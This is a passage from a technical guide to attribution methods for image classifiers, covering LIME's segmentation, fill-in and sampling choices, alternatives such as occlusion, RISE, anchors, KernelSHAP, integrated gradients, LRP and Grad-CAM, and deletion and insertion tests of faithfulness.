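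The choice of regions also affected whether LIME revealed a shortcut. Earlier research had found that many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes specific to their class, and that covering these codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents and averaged about 39th in the other 10. A code takes up very little of the page, so SLIC tends to merge it with the paper around it.

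Someone looking only at the SLIC maps would probably have missed the code in most of these documents. However, the sample is small and includes only documents for which the text-box maps ranked the code first. Covering the code in each document and rerunning the classifier would show more directly how much its output depended on the code.

### Fill-in

A good fill-in has to remove the evidence in a region without adding anything that affects the classifier. These aims often conflict. A photograph with half its area replaced by flat grey patches is unlike any of the ordinary photographs a classifier is trained on, so the classifier's prediction may depend on the patches.

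In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a classifier recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. Greying out the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A surrogate fitted to such pictures could give the background far too much weight.

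They also looked at the classifier's predictions for 100,000 images that LIME had altered with grey patches. For about a fifth of them, the top prediction was one of three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). In one set of samples made from a photograph of a dog, the classifier labelled four out of five as "paper towel". If the probability of "dog" is close to zero whichever regions are hidden, the coefficients are mostly noise.

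The problem affects microscope images as well as everyday photographs. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that solid-colour patches create artefacts that don't look like tissue and distort the explanation.

#### What remains after hiding

Simple fills can also leave too much evidence in the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. The classifier chose the correct bird class for 92.3% of the originals. It still did so for 26.4% of the pictures when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out and 4.4% when they used random noise. A grey patch can still have the outline of a bird. Blurring removes especially little evidence. Even after they blurred entire pictures, the average probability of the original class was 0.32, when chance would be 0.001.

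The fourth method was inpainting, in which a generative network creates content that fits the surroundings. It left 8.9% of the birds recognisable. Noise therefore removed more evidence than inpainting but produces much less natural pictures.

By default, the software fills a hidden region with its mean colour. This is fast and avoids harsh contrasts, but it hides little when the region is nearly uniform. Other colours don't reliably solve this. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight colour-based fills, including black and the average colour of neighbouring regions, on a photograph that the classifier labelled "band-aid". LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them.

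#### Inpainting with LIME-G and LILI

LIME-G, by Agarwal and Nguyen, replaces LIME's grey fill with content from an inpainting network called DeepFill and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. LILI, by Lindl and colleagues, uses a newer network, LaMa, and hides a few extra pixels around each region because superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object visible. In one picture, LaMa used such remnants to redraw three rose hips that were supposed to be hidden, but filled in background when the mask was wider.

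LILI's pictures were much closer to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image realism on which lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. But realism alone is a poor reason to choose a fill-in, because a network that perfectly restored every hidden object would score even better and its samples would be useless for LIME.

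There is only modest evidence that inpainting makes explanations more faithful. LIME-G improved LIME's deletion score on ImageNet from 0.136 to 0.117. It also located objects slightly better, with an error of 26.6% instead of 28.1%, but that test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. All the images in these tests were correctly classified, so the results are weak evidence about explanations of misclassified images.

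Lindl and colleagues used the saliency metric, which crops the picture to the highlighted regions and measures how confidently the classifier recognises the crop, favouring small crops. Lower scores are better. On 100 images, the mean score was −1.63 for LIME, between −1.64 and −1.74 for LIME-G, and −1.82 for the best version of LILI. For crops of equal size, LILI's lead over LIME corresponds to a probability about 21% higher. This lead is small compared with the variation between images, and it depends on the margin. With a margin of eight pixels, LILI scored −1.69, worse than LIME-G with the same margin.

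The two studies' results on stability conflict. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 images ten times and compared the rankings of the ten most important regions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. They suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content of a filled region depends on which other regions are hidden, whereas the region's mean colour is always the same.

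Agarwal and Nguyen found the opposite, that LIME-G was steadier than LIME. According to their supplement, *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the rank correlation between runs with 50 regions was 0.573 for LIME and 0.667 for LIME-G. With 150 regions, it was 0.155 for LIME and 0.379 for LIME-G. The most likely reason for the conflict is that their version of LIME used grey patches, while Lindl and colleagues used mean colours. Agarwal and Nguyen also used a different classifier and only 500 samples per run. LIME-G therefore seems steadier than LIME with grey patches, but not necessarily steadier than LIME with its current defaults.

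Inpainting has another weakness when the background is the suspected cause of the error. If LIME hides one patch of snow in a snowy field, the inpainter will probably fill it with more snow. When most of the background is missing, the inpainter may copy parts of the object into it. Agarwal and Nguyen found feathers and beaks in backgrounds generated by DeepFill. When a snow shortcut is suspected, a second test with a fill that clearly differs from snow is useful, even though the fill looks less natural.

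Cost may also matter. One explanation took Lindl and colleagues about 4 seconds with LIME, 9 with LIME-G and 12 with LILI.

### Number of samples and kernel width

The random differences between LIME runs shrink roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving them takes about four times as many. More regions also require more samples, so the software's default of 1,000 may be plenty for 20 regions but too few for 150.

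Three variants of LIME try to make its explanations more stable. One of them, S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), chooses the number of samples automatically. It adds features to the explanation one at a time, testing at each step whether the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it calculates how many samples the test needs and starts again. If the lead is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME needs four times as many samples. The user has to set an upper limit, because no number of samples can separate two equally important features.

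Zhou and colleagues showed the problem on tabular breast cancer data, not on images. In 100 runs with 1,000 samples each, only three features appeared in every list of the top five. S-LIME also selects features with the lasso, which the image software doesn't use by default.

BayLIME starts from an existing estimate of each region's importance and updates it with new samples. The estimate can come from another explanation method, such as Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that this makes explanations less sensitive to the kernel width, and that the method behaves like LIME without an informative starting estimate. The starting estimate is the same in every run, so it makes the results more consistent even if it is wrong.

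In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) change how LIME draws its masks. They analyse a version of LIME that gives a picture with k hidden regions the weight exp(−k/σ²). At a kernel width σ of 0.25, hiding a single region lowers the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding 10 regions out of 20 lowers it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every sample then has a negligible weight, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. In one example, two runs with 16,384 samples each still produced clearly different explanations.

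GLIME draws more samples near the original picture instead of drawing distant ones and then giving them almost no weight. One version keeps each region with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. It converges to the same explanation as LIME's weighting but needs far fewer samples. The probability of keeping a region is 0.73 at σ = 1 and 0.9999999 at σ = 0.25, where nearly every sample would be the unaltered photograph.

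The software's default cosine distance avoids these extreme weights. They can occur if someone changes the distance measure but keeps the width of 0.25, so the two settings should change together.

A wider kernel gives steadier results but a less local explanation. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data. In its simulation, smaller widths recovered the known structure more clearly, but a real photograph has no known structure to check against.

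Stabilising LIME doesn't correct a bad choice of regions or fill-in. When Knab and colleagues replaced ordinary LIME with each of these variants, most results changed by only a few images out of 100, while changing the segmentation often changed them by 30 or more. They ran BayLIME without an informative starting estimate, so they didn't test it fully. With about 20 regions, it is still worth improving the segmentation before the sampling method.

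### A short procedure

These steps apply to an explanation of either the predicted or the true class.

1. Draw the region boundaries over the picture. If a suspected cue shares its region with something else, change the segmentation before running LIME.
2. Classify the picture with every region hidden. If the class probability stays high, the fill-in leaves evidence behind. Then look at a few dozen altered pictures and their predicted classes. If most of them get the same unrelated answer, the fill-in is affecting the classifier.
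3. Run LIME five to ten times with the same regions but different random masks, and compare the rankings of the top regions. If the order keeps changing, take more samples or use fewer regions. If two regions still swap places, treat them as tied.
4. Report R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original picture next to the classifier's actual probability. Include the segmentation, fill-in, number of samples and kernel width, so that others can repeat the analysis.
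5. Repeat the explanation with a different kind of segmentation and a different fill-in. Region rankings can't be compared directly across segmentations, so compare the highlighted parts of the picture. A part that stands out in only one version may be a product of the settings, or it may be a small cue that the other segmentation merged with its surroundings, like the codes on the scanned documents. Hiding just that part and running the classifier again can help to distinguish the two.

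## Other ways to find the regions behind a prediction

LIME needs about 1,000 runs of the classifier, its map depends on how the user divides the picture, and it underrates regions that matter only in combination. Other methods avoid some of these problems but have their own. Some only query the classifier, as LIME does, while others also use the network's internals and are usually much faster.

### Occlusion

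The simplest method is to cover one part of the picture and see what changes. The score of a region r is

O(r) = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

where f is the classifier's score for the chosen class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the output at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable class at each position. With the face covered and the ball visible, the classifier answered "tennis ball".

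This second kind of map is especially useful for a misclassified image because it shows which positions of the square correct the error. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) applies occlusion to a photograph of an Afghan hound that the network confuses with an ice lolly, and treats this as a sign that the case needs further investigation.

Covering a region can also raise the score. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class, so negative values are worth displaying too. It also compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That choice is based on how the maps look, but the best size for finding a cause depends on how large the cause is.

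The amount of computation depends on the number of positions. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel picture has 21 positions in each direction, so the map takes 441 runs.

Occlusion typically fails when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example of two interchangeable patches of snow, both would score 0. Occlusion also counts shared evidence more than once. In the earlier husky example, the snow scores 0.7 and the head 0.2, for a total of 0.9, but hiding the whole picture lowers the probability by only 0.8.

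### RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the picture at once, as LIME does, but uses neither superpixels nor a surrogate model. It starts from a 7×7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it to slightly larger than the picture with soft edges between the cells, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the picture by this mask dims the hidden parts to black. The mask has soft edges because a sharply cut shape can itself be evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon.

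With N masks M₁ to M_N, the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5 in their experiments. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, the formula gives the average score of the pictures in which the pixel is visible.

LIME's coefficient for a very wide kernel is twice the difference between that average and the average over all masks. With the same masks and fill-in, RISE and wide-kernel LIME would therefore rank the regions identically. But RISE doesn't subtract the overall average, so a region with no effect does not score zero. In the husky example, the snow would get 0.80, the head 0.55 and the irrelevant tree 0.475. A moderately high score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other regions.

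Petsiuk and colleagues use this method to investigate why a ResNet-50 mistakenly identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep may be scarce in the training data. The map can't confirm this, but counting the black sheep in the training set would help test it.

RISE is slow because it needs thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. When RISE fails, it typically produces a noisy map with highlights scattered over the background, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones. The map also blurs small cues because the grid cells are 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture.

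### Anchors

An anchor is a set of regions that is enough to preserve the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define a set A as an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z keeps every region in A ) ≥ τ

where f is now the predicted class, z is a randomly altered picture and the threshold τ is 0.95. The output is a cut-out of the picture instead of a graded map.

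For images, the method keeps some superpixels and covers the rest with parts of another photograph instead of grey patches. In one example, the anchor for "beagle" consisted of several parts of the dog. The classifier still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the surroundings showed water, sky or a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the altered pictures look bizarre, but they show that the network doesn't need the dog's legs to predict "beagle".

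The search starts with an empty set and adds one region at a time, keeping the ten most promising sets at each step. It runs the classifier more often on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Among the sets that meet the threshold, it ranks sets higher if they apply to more of the altered pictures, and these are usually smaller. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Anchors have two drawbacks for studying errors. They explain only the class that the classifier chose, so a misclassified picture has no anchor for its true class. Predictions near the boundary between two classes also tend to need very specific anchors. In an example with tabular data, the classifier predicted a high salary with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions. So if the classifier only just got a photograph wrong, the anchor may cover most of the picture. Ribeiro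 and colleagues say LIME may be preferable in such cases.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide a model's output among its inputs. For an image, imagine starting with every region hidden and revealing them one by one in random order. A region's Shapley value is the change in the score when that region appears, averaged over all possible orders:

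φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all M regions, and f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

In the husky example, the snow adds 0.6 if it appears before the head and 0.7 if it appears after, so its value is the average, 0.65. The head adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15, and the tree's value is 0. These values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full picture (0.9) and the fully hidden one (0.1).

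Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the original input gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes no less than before in every combination with other features. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

#### Evidence that needs several regions

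Shapley values and LIME with a wide kernel agree in the husky example because no more than two regions interact, but they differ when more regions interact. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if p particular regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. When the regions appear in random order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the p regions appears. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/p.

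Wide-kernel LIME gives each of the p regions a coefficient of only 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. A random mask keeps all p regions with probability 1/2ᵖ, or 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ if one of them is certain to be visible, and the coefficient is twice the difference between these probabilities.

With p = 5, each region gets 0.2 from Shapley and 0.0625 from LIME. The Shapley values still add up to 1, unlike LIME's coefficients.

This can change which part of the map stands out. In the earlier example of an animal's head cut into five pieces, LIME ranked a patch of background worth 0.1 above every piece of the head. Shapley values divide the head's contribution of 0.8 equally among the pieces, so each gets 0.16 and outranks the background. The ranking still depends on the segmentation, though. If the head were cut into nine pieces, each would get 0.089 and rank below the background again. The values for the whole head would still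 add up to 0.8.

The next table compares the score of each relevant region in three such detectors.

| Method | Both of two regions needed | Either of two regions enough | All of five regions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Occlusion is a useful second method when Shapley values split the credit for a prediction between two regions. It can distinguish evidence that needs both regions from evidence that needs only one of them, which Shapley values can't do.

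#### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs the score for every mask. With 60 regions, that is more than a billion billion runs. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values by fitting a linear surrogate as LIME does, but it drops the complexity penalty and weights each mask by

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of visible regions and C(M, s) is the number of masks with that many. The weight is infinite for the original picture and the fully hidden one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. With 60 regions, all the masks that hide a single region have a combined weight of 1, as do all those that show a single region. The masks that hide exactly half of the regions have a combined weight of 0.07. LIME's software, by contrast, draws nearly all its samples from around the halfway point.

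*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that the choice of weights considerably changes how a linear surrogate divides non-linear effects. It also shows that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of random orders. Those tests used decision trees with 10 and 100 features, so they give little idea of how many runs a photograph needs.

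KernelSHAP's main weakness is that it still needs a fill-in for the hidden regions. In theory, f(S) is the model's average output over everything those regions could plausibly contain, given the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee approximate this by assuming that features are independent and, for a single average fill-in, that the model is linear. Neither assumption holds here, because neighbouring parts of a photograph depend on each other and neural networks are nonlinear. The values can therefore satisfy all the requirements and still reflect the classifier's response to grey patches.

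### Gradients

When the network itself is available, a single backward pass gives the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. Software uses the same calculation to train networks. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* describes the gradient as the basis of a linear approximation near the picture x₀:

f(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w is the gradient of f at x₀

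A gradient map usually shows the largest absolute value of w across the three colour channels at each pixel. It has full pixel resolution and takes almost no compute, but it measures how the score responds to tiny changes in a pixel, not how much that pixel contributed to the score.

Suppose a score rises with the brightness of a patch until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the patch has a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though removing the patch would lower the score from 1 to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that this effect, called saturation, can occur in real networks when their predictions are confident. The gradient map for a confident but wrong prediction may therefore be nearly empty or very noisy.

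#### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient along a path instead of at one point. The user chooses a baseline image x′, such as a black picture, and blends it gradually into the photograph x. The score of pixel u is

IGᵤ = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵤ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from brightness 0 to 2, and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the patch a score of 1, which is the correct contribution.

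The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. As α increases, f changes at the rate Σ (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂f/∂xᵤ, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change between the baseline and the photograph. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so comparing the sum of the pixel scores with f(x) − f(x′) is an easy way to check whether it used enough steps.

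Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 steps, compared with LIME's 1,000 runs. Each step also needs a backward pass, but the method is still much faster. It doesn't work for models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the map is blank.

The choice of baseline is the main difficulty. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero because xᵤ − x′ᵤ is zero. With a black baseline, the wool of the black sheep in Petsiuk and colleagues' photograph would get scores close to zero, even though RISE found that the sheep was the evidence for "cow". A white baseline would have the same problem with snow. It therefore helps to use at least two very different baselines and check which regions appear in only one of the maps.

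#### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look speckled because the gradient varies sharply between almost identical pictures. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ m(x + εᵢ)

Here m is any gradient-based map and each εᵢ is a new sample of noise. The method takes n times as much computation as a single map. The user also has to choose the amount of noise, since too little leaves the speckle and too much means the maps explain images that no longer resemble the original.

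*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a proof that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation on average if they use the same noise. Agreement between them would therefore add little evidence that either is right.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the chosen class and distributes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) notes that its inventors designed it for image classifiers. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevance R in every layer adds up to the same total:

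Σ R (pixels) = … = Σ R (last hidden layer) = logit

In an ordinary layer, each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the neuron's activity. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function that transforms each number separately, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

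When contributions have opposite signs, they can nearly cancel, which makes the relevance scores very large. If the inputs contributed 10 and −9, the same rule gives them scores of 60 and −54. A common variant, ε-LRP, limits this by adding a small number to the denominator, but some relevance is then lost, so the total is no longer exact.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and its map can have pixel resolution. However, users have to choose a suitable rule for each type of layer, and different rules can produce different maps. LRP also has a hidden baseline. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with a reference value, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference values set to zero.

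### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, which were the standard image classifiers for most of the 2010s, build up a stack of feature maps. Each map, or channel, is a small grid that records where the network detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM combines the last of these grids into a single map for the chosen class c. With N cells per grid, it first averages the gradient of the class score over each channel k:

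αₖ = (1/N) · Σₚ ∂f_c/∂Aₖ(p)

Here Aₖ(p) is the activity of channel k in cell p. Grad-CAM then adds up the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero:

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p))

The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and displays it as a smooth heatmap. Producing the heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass. Setting negative values to zero removes the regions that counted against the class.

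The heatmap's smoothness is misleading because the underlying grid is coarse. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses 320×320-pixel images, which produce a 10×10 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. A small metal token on an X-ray might occupy less than one cell. A cell's activity can also depend on pixels well outside the area it covers on the heatmap.

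Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that averaging the gradient over a whole channel also dilutes evidence from small targets, because it assumes that the channel matters equally everywhere. Their method keeps the gradient's spatial pattern and combines layers with different resolutions. Combining layers raised the share of maps whose highest point fell on the annotated object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest. This test measures location, so it supports their point about resolution more than any claim about faithfulness.

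Score-CAM uses each channel as a mask and records the class score, so it doesn't need gradients. It has to run the model once per channel, and in tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues it was about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods.

#### Why the class activation map repeats the logit

Many convolutional networks end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel by its average over the grid, and a linear layer then multiplies these averages by class-specific weights and adds a bias. With weights w_kc and a bias b_c, the logit of class c is

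z_c = b_c + Σₖ w_kc · [ (1/N) · Σₚ Aₖ(p) ]

Both sums are finite, so their order doesn't matter:

z_c − b_c = (1/N) · Σₚ [ Σₖ w_kc · Aₖ(p) ]

The expression in the last brackets is the class activation map, M_c(p), a predecessor of Grad-CAM. Its average over all cells therefore equals the logit minus the bias. Suppose the map for "barn" has four cells, with values of 8, 2, 1.2 and 0, and the bias is 0.2. The average of the map is 2.8, so the logit is 3.0.

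Grad-CAM produces almost the same map in such a network. The gradient of z_c with respect to every cell of channel k is w_kc/N, so the weighted sum of the channels is M_c(p)/N. Grad-CAM then only sets the negative values to zero. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight X-rays. After rescaling, the largest difference between the two calculations was about 0.000015, while the highest value in the maps was 31.25.

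A high logit for the predicted class guarantees a high average in that class's map, even if the prediction is wrong, so a strong map is no further evidence that the prediction is right. The map does show where in the image the evidence lies, which the logit does not. Whether that location helps to detect errors has to be tested separately.

Most displays rescale each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which hides even the connection with the logit. A class with a very low logit can then have a map as vivid as that of the predicted class. Plotting the original values, including negative ones, on a common scale is a better way to compare two classes.

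### Vision transformers and image-text models

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers repeatedly mix information between tokens. Many of these models also have a class token, which collects information from the patches and produces the prediction. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained has 400 patch tokens and one class token.

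Query-only methods work on a transformer unchanged. Grad-CAM needs adapting, because this transformer has no pooling step and the identity above doesn't hold. Chapagai and colleagues applied it to the patch tokens that enter the last attention layer, but the maps were poor. At the three sites, between 21% and 51% of the maps for findings the transformer reported were less concentrated on the chest than an evenly coloured map would be, compared with less than 3% for their convolutional network.

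Chapagai and colleagues also compared how strongly different methods' maps concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's correlation with either was only 0.08 to 0.22. A likely reason is that a patch token in a late layer already contains information from other parts of the picture. They did not test methods designed for transformers, so their results are a reason for caution about reusing Grad-CAM on transformers but don't show that transformer explanations in general are unreliable.

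Elisha and colleagues list several methods for finding the regions behind a prediction. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate which tokens influenced each other. These weights are the same whichever class the user wants to explain, so rollout can't separate evidence for "husky" from evidence for "wolf". Transformer Attribution adds relevance propagation to produce a class-specific map, and a later generalisation covers models that combine images and text.

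#### AttnLRP and its successors

Early versions of LRP for transformers handled only part of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that they skipped the blocks between the attention layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for attention and normalisation layers as well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of it:

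R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f(x)

The symbol ∇̃ stands for a gradient that the software computes with modified rules at the non-linear steps, including attention and normalisation. The explanation needs only one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as a plain gradient.

Later research tries to make the method easier to apply and more complete. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to the elementary operations that deep-learning software records when it computes gradients. DynamicLRP therefore doesn't need a separate implementation for each architecture, but it still needs access to the network. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers must also account for the model's information about each token's position.

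LRP's relevance scores can differ from the effect of removing an input, as the title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) indicates. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* applies the method to forecasting, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* applies it to text, but neither shows how well it explains a misclassified photograph. Hiding the highest-ranked patches and running the classifier again is a way to check that takes little computation.

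#### When the answer is text

An image-text model can produce a map for any word to which it assigns a probability. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a model that captioned a photograph "A horse and carriage on a city street". They obtained separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", although "white" was not in the caption. Someone studying an error can likewise make a map for the name of the true class, even if the model's output does not include it.

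Some services return only the text of the answer, without probabilities, so each altered picture shows only whether the model still names the class. Occlusion and anchors can work with this, but they miss effects too small to change the answer.

When a model answers questions about images, the cause of an error may also be in the question rather than the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that answered "dog" when they asked which animal a photograph showed. The anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a question about a toenail in a flowchart. An attribution map of the photograph alone would not have shown this, so rewording the question is worth doing before studying the image.

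### Choosing a method

If the classifier returns only scores, occlusion is a good place to start, because each value measures the effect of one visible change. KernelSHAP is better when several regions probably affect the score together and there is time for many runs. With full access to a convolutional network, Grad-CAM quickly shows roughly where large cues are, and integrated gradients can then add detail. For a transformer, AttnLRP is a more natural choice than Grad-CAM.

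The table assumes one map for one class. A gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, which the table counts as one call.

| Method | Access needed | Model calls | Resolution | Specific to a class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | scores | 1,000 by default | superpixel | yes |
| Occlusion | scores | one per position, often hundreds | size of the square | yes |
| RISE | scores | 4,000 to 8,000 | blurred 7×7 grid | yes |
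| Anchors | predicted class | varies with the search | superpixel | predicted class only |
| KernelSHAP | scores | 2ᴹ if exact, fewer with sampling | superpixel | yes |
| Plain gradient | gradients | 1 | pixel | yes |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20 or more | pixel | yes |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | one per noisy copy | pixel | yes |
| LRP and AttnLRP | all layers | 1 | pixel or patch | yes |
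| Class activation map | last feature maps and class weights | 1 for all classes | feature-map cell | yes |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and gradients | 1 | feature-map cell | yes |
| Score-CAM | feature maps and scores | one per channel | feature-map cell | yes |
| Attention rollout | attention weights | 1 | patch | no |

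## Checking that an explanation reflects the classifier

An edge detector draws a line wherever the brightness of a picture changes sharply, without using a classifier or training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared its output with attribution maps for the network Inception v3, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre, so anything that traces outlines will highlight that object and look like a sensible explanation.

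Comparing a map with a box that a person drew around the object measures the map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the classifier. When an image is misclassified, it may also contain no object of the predicted class to draw a box around.

The tests below instead compare the map with the classifier's behaviour. The first tests need only the image and the classifier's scores, and the later ones need the network's weights or a newly trained network.

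### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels or regions first, a few at a time, and records the probability of the explained class after each step. If the prediction depends on the regions at the top of the ranking, the probability falls quickly. With n equal steps and probabilities p₀ to pₙ, the score is the area under the curve:

D = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ)/2

A lower area is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher area is better.

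Suppose a picture has four regions of equal size and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9. The table shows how this probability changes as the regions are removed, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

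The averages of neighbouring values in the first row are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.30. In the second row they are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.70. The map's ordering of the regions is much better than the reverse ordering.

The second row read backwards is also the insertion curve for the map's own order. Restoring the top region to an empty picture gives 0.6, restoring the next gives 0.8, and so on, so the insertion score is also 0.70. This holds only if both tests use the same fill-in. But Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because blurring removes too little evidence, and a blurred picture for insertion, because regions restored to a plain background have misleadingly sharp outlines.

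The area under a deletion or insertion curve means little alone because it depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If the classifier chose the wrong class with a probability of only 0.35, the deletion area will probably be low whatever the map looks like. It is fairer to compare the area with those from ten or twenty random orders of the same regions in the same picture. Averages over many images can also hide how close the methods are. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion scores of 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677 respectively.

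Deletion and insertion detect a ranking that is unrelated to the prediction. They are poor at several other things:

- If either of two patches of snow is enough for "wolf", removing the first changes nothing, so a correct map can get a poor score.
- Both tests follow one class at a time, so they don't measure whether the highlighted regions distinguish it from a similar class.
- The shape of the map matters as well as its accuracy. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that combining several layers worsened their method's deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510, while its insertion score barely changed. They suggest that a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the picture less than removing one solid patch.

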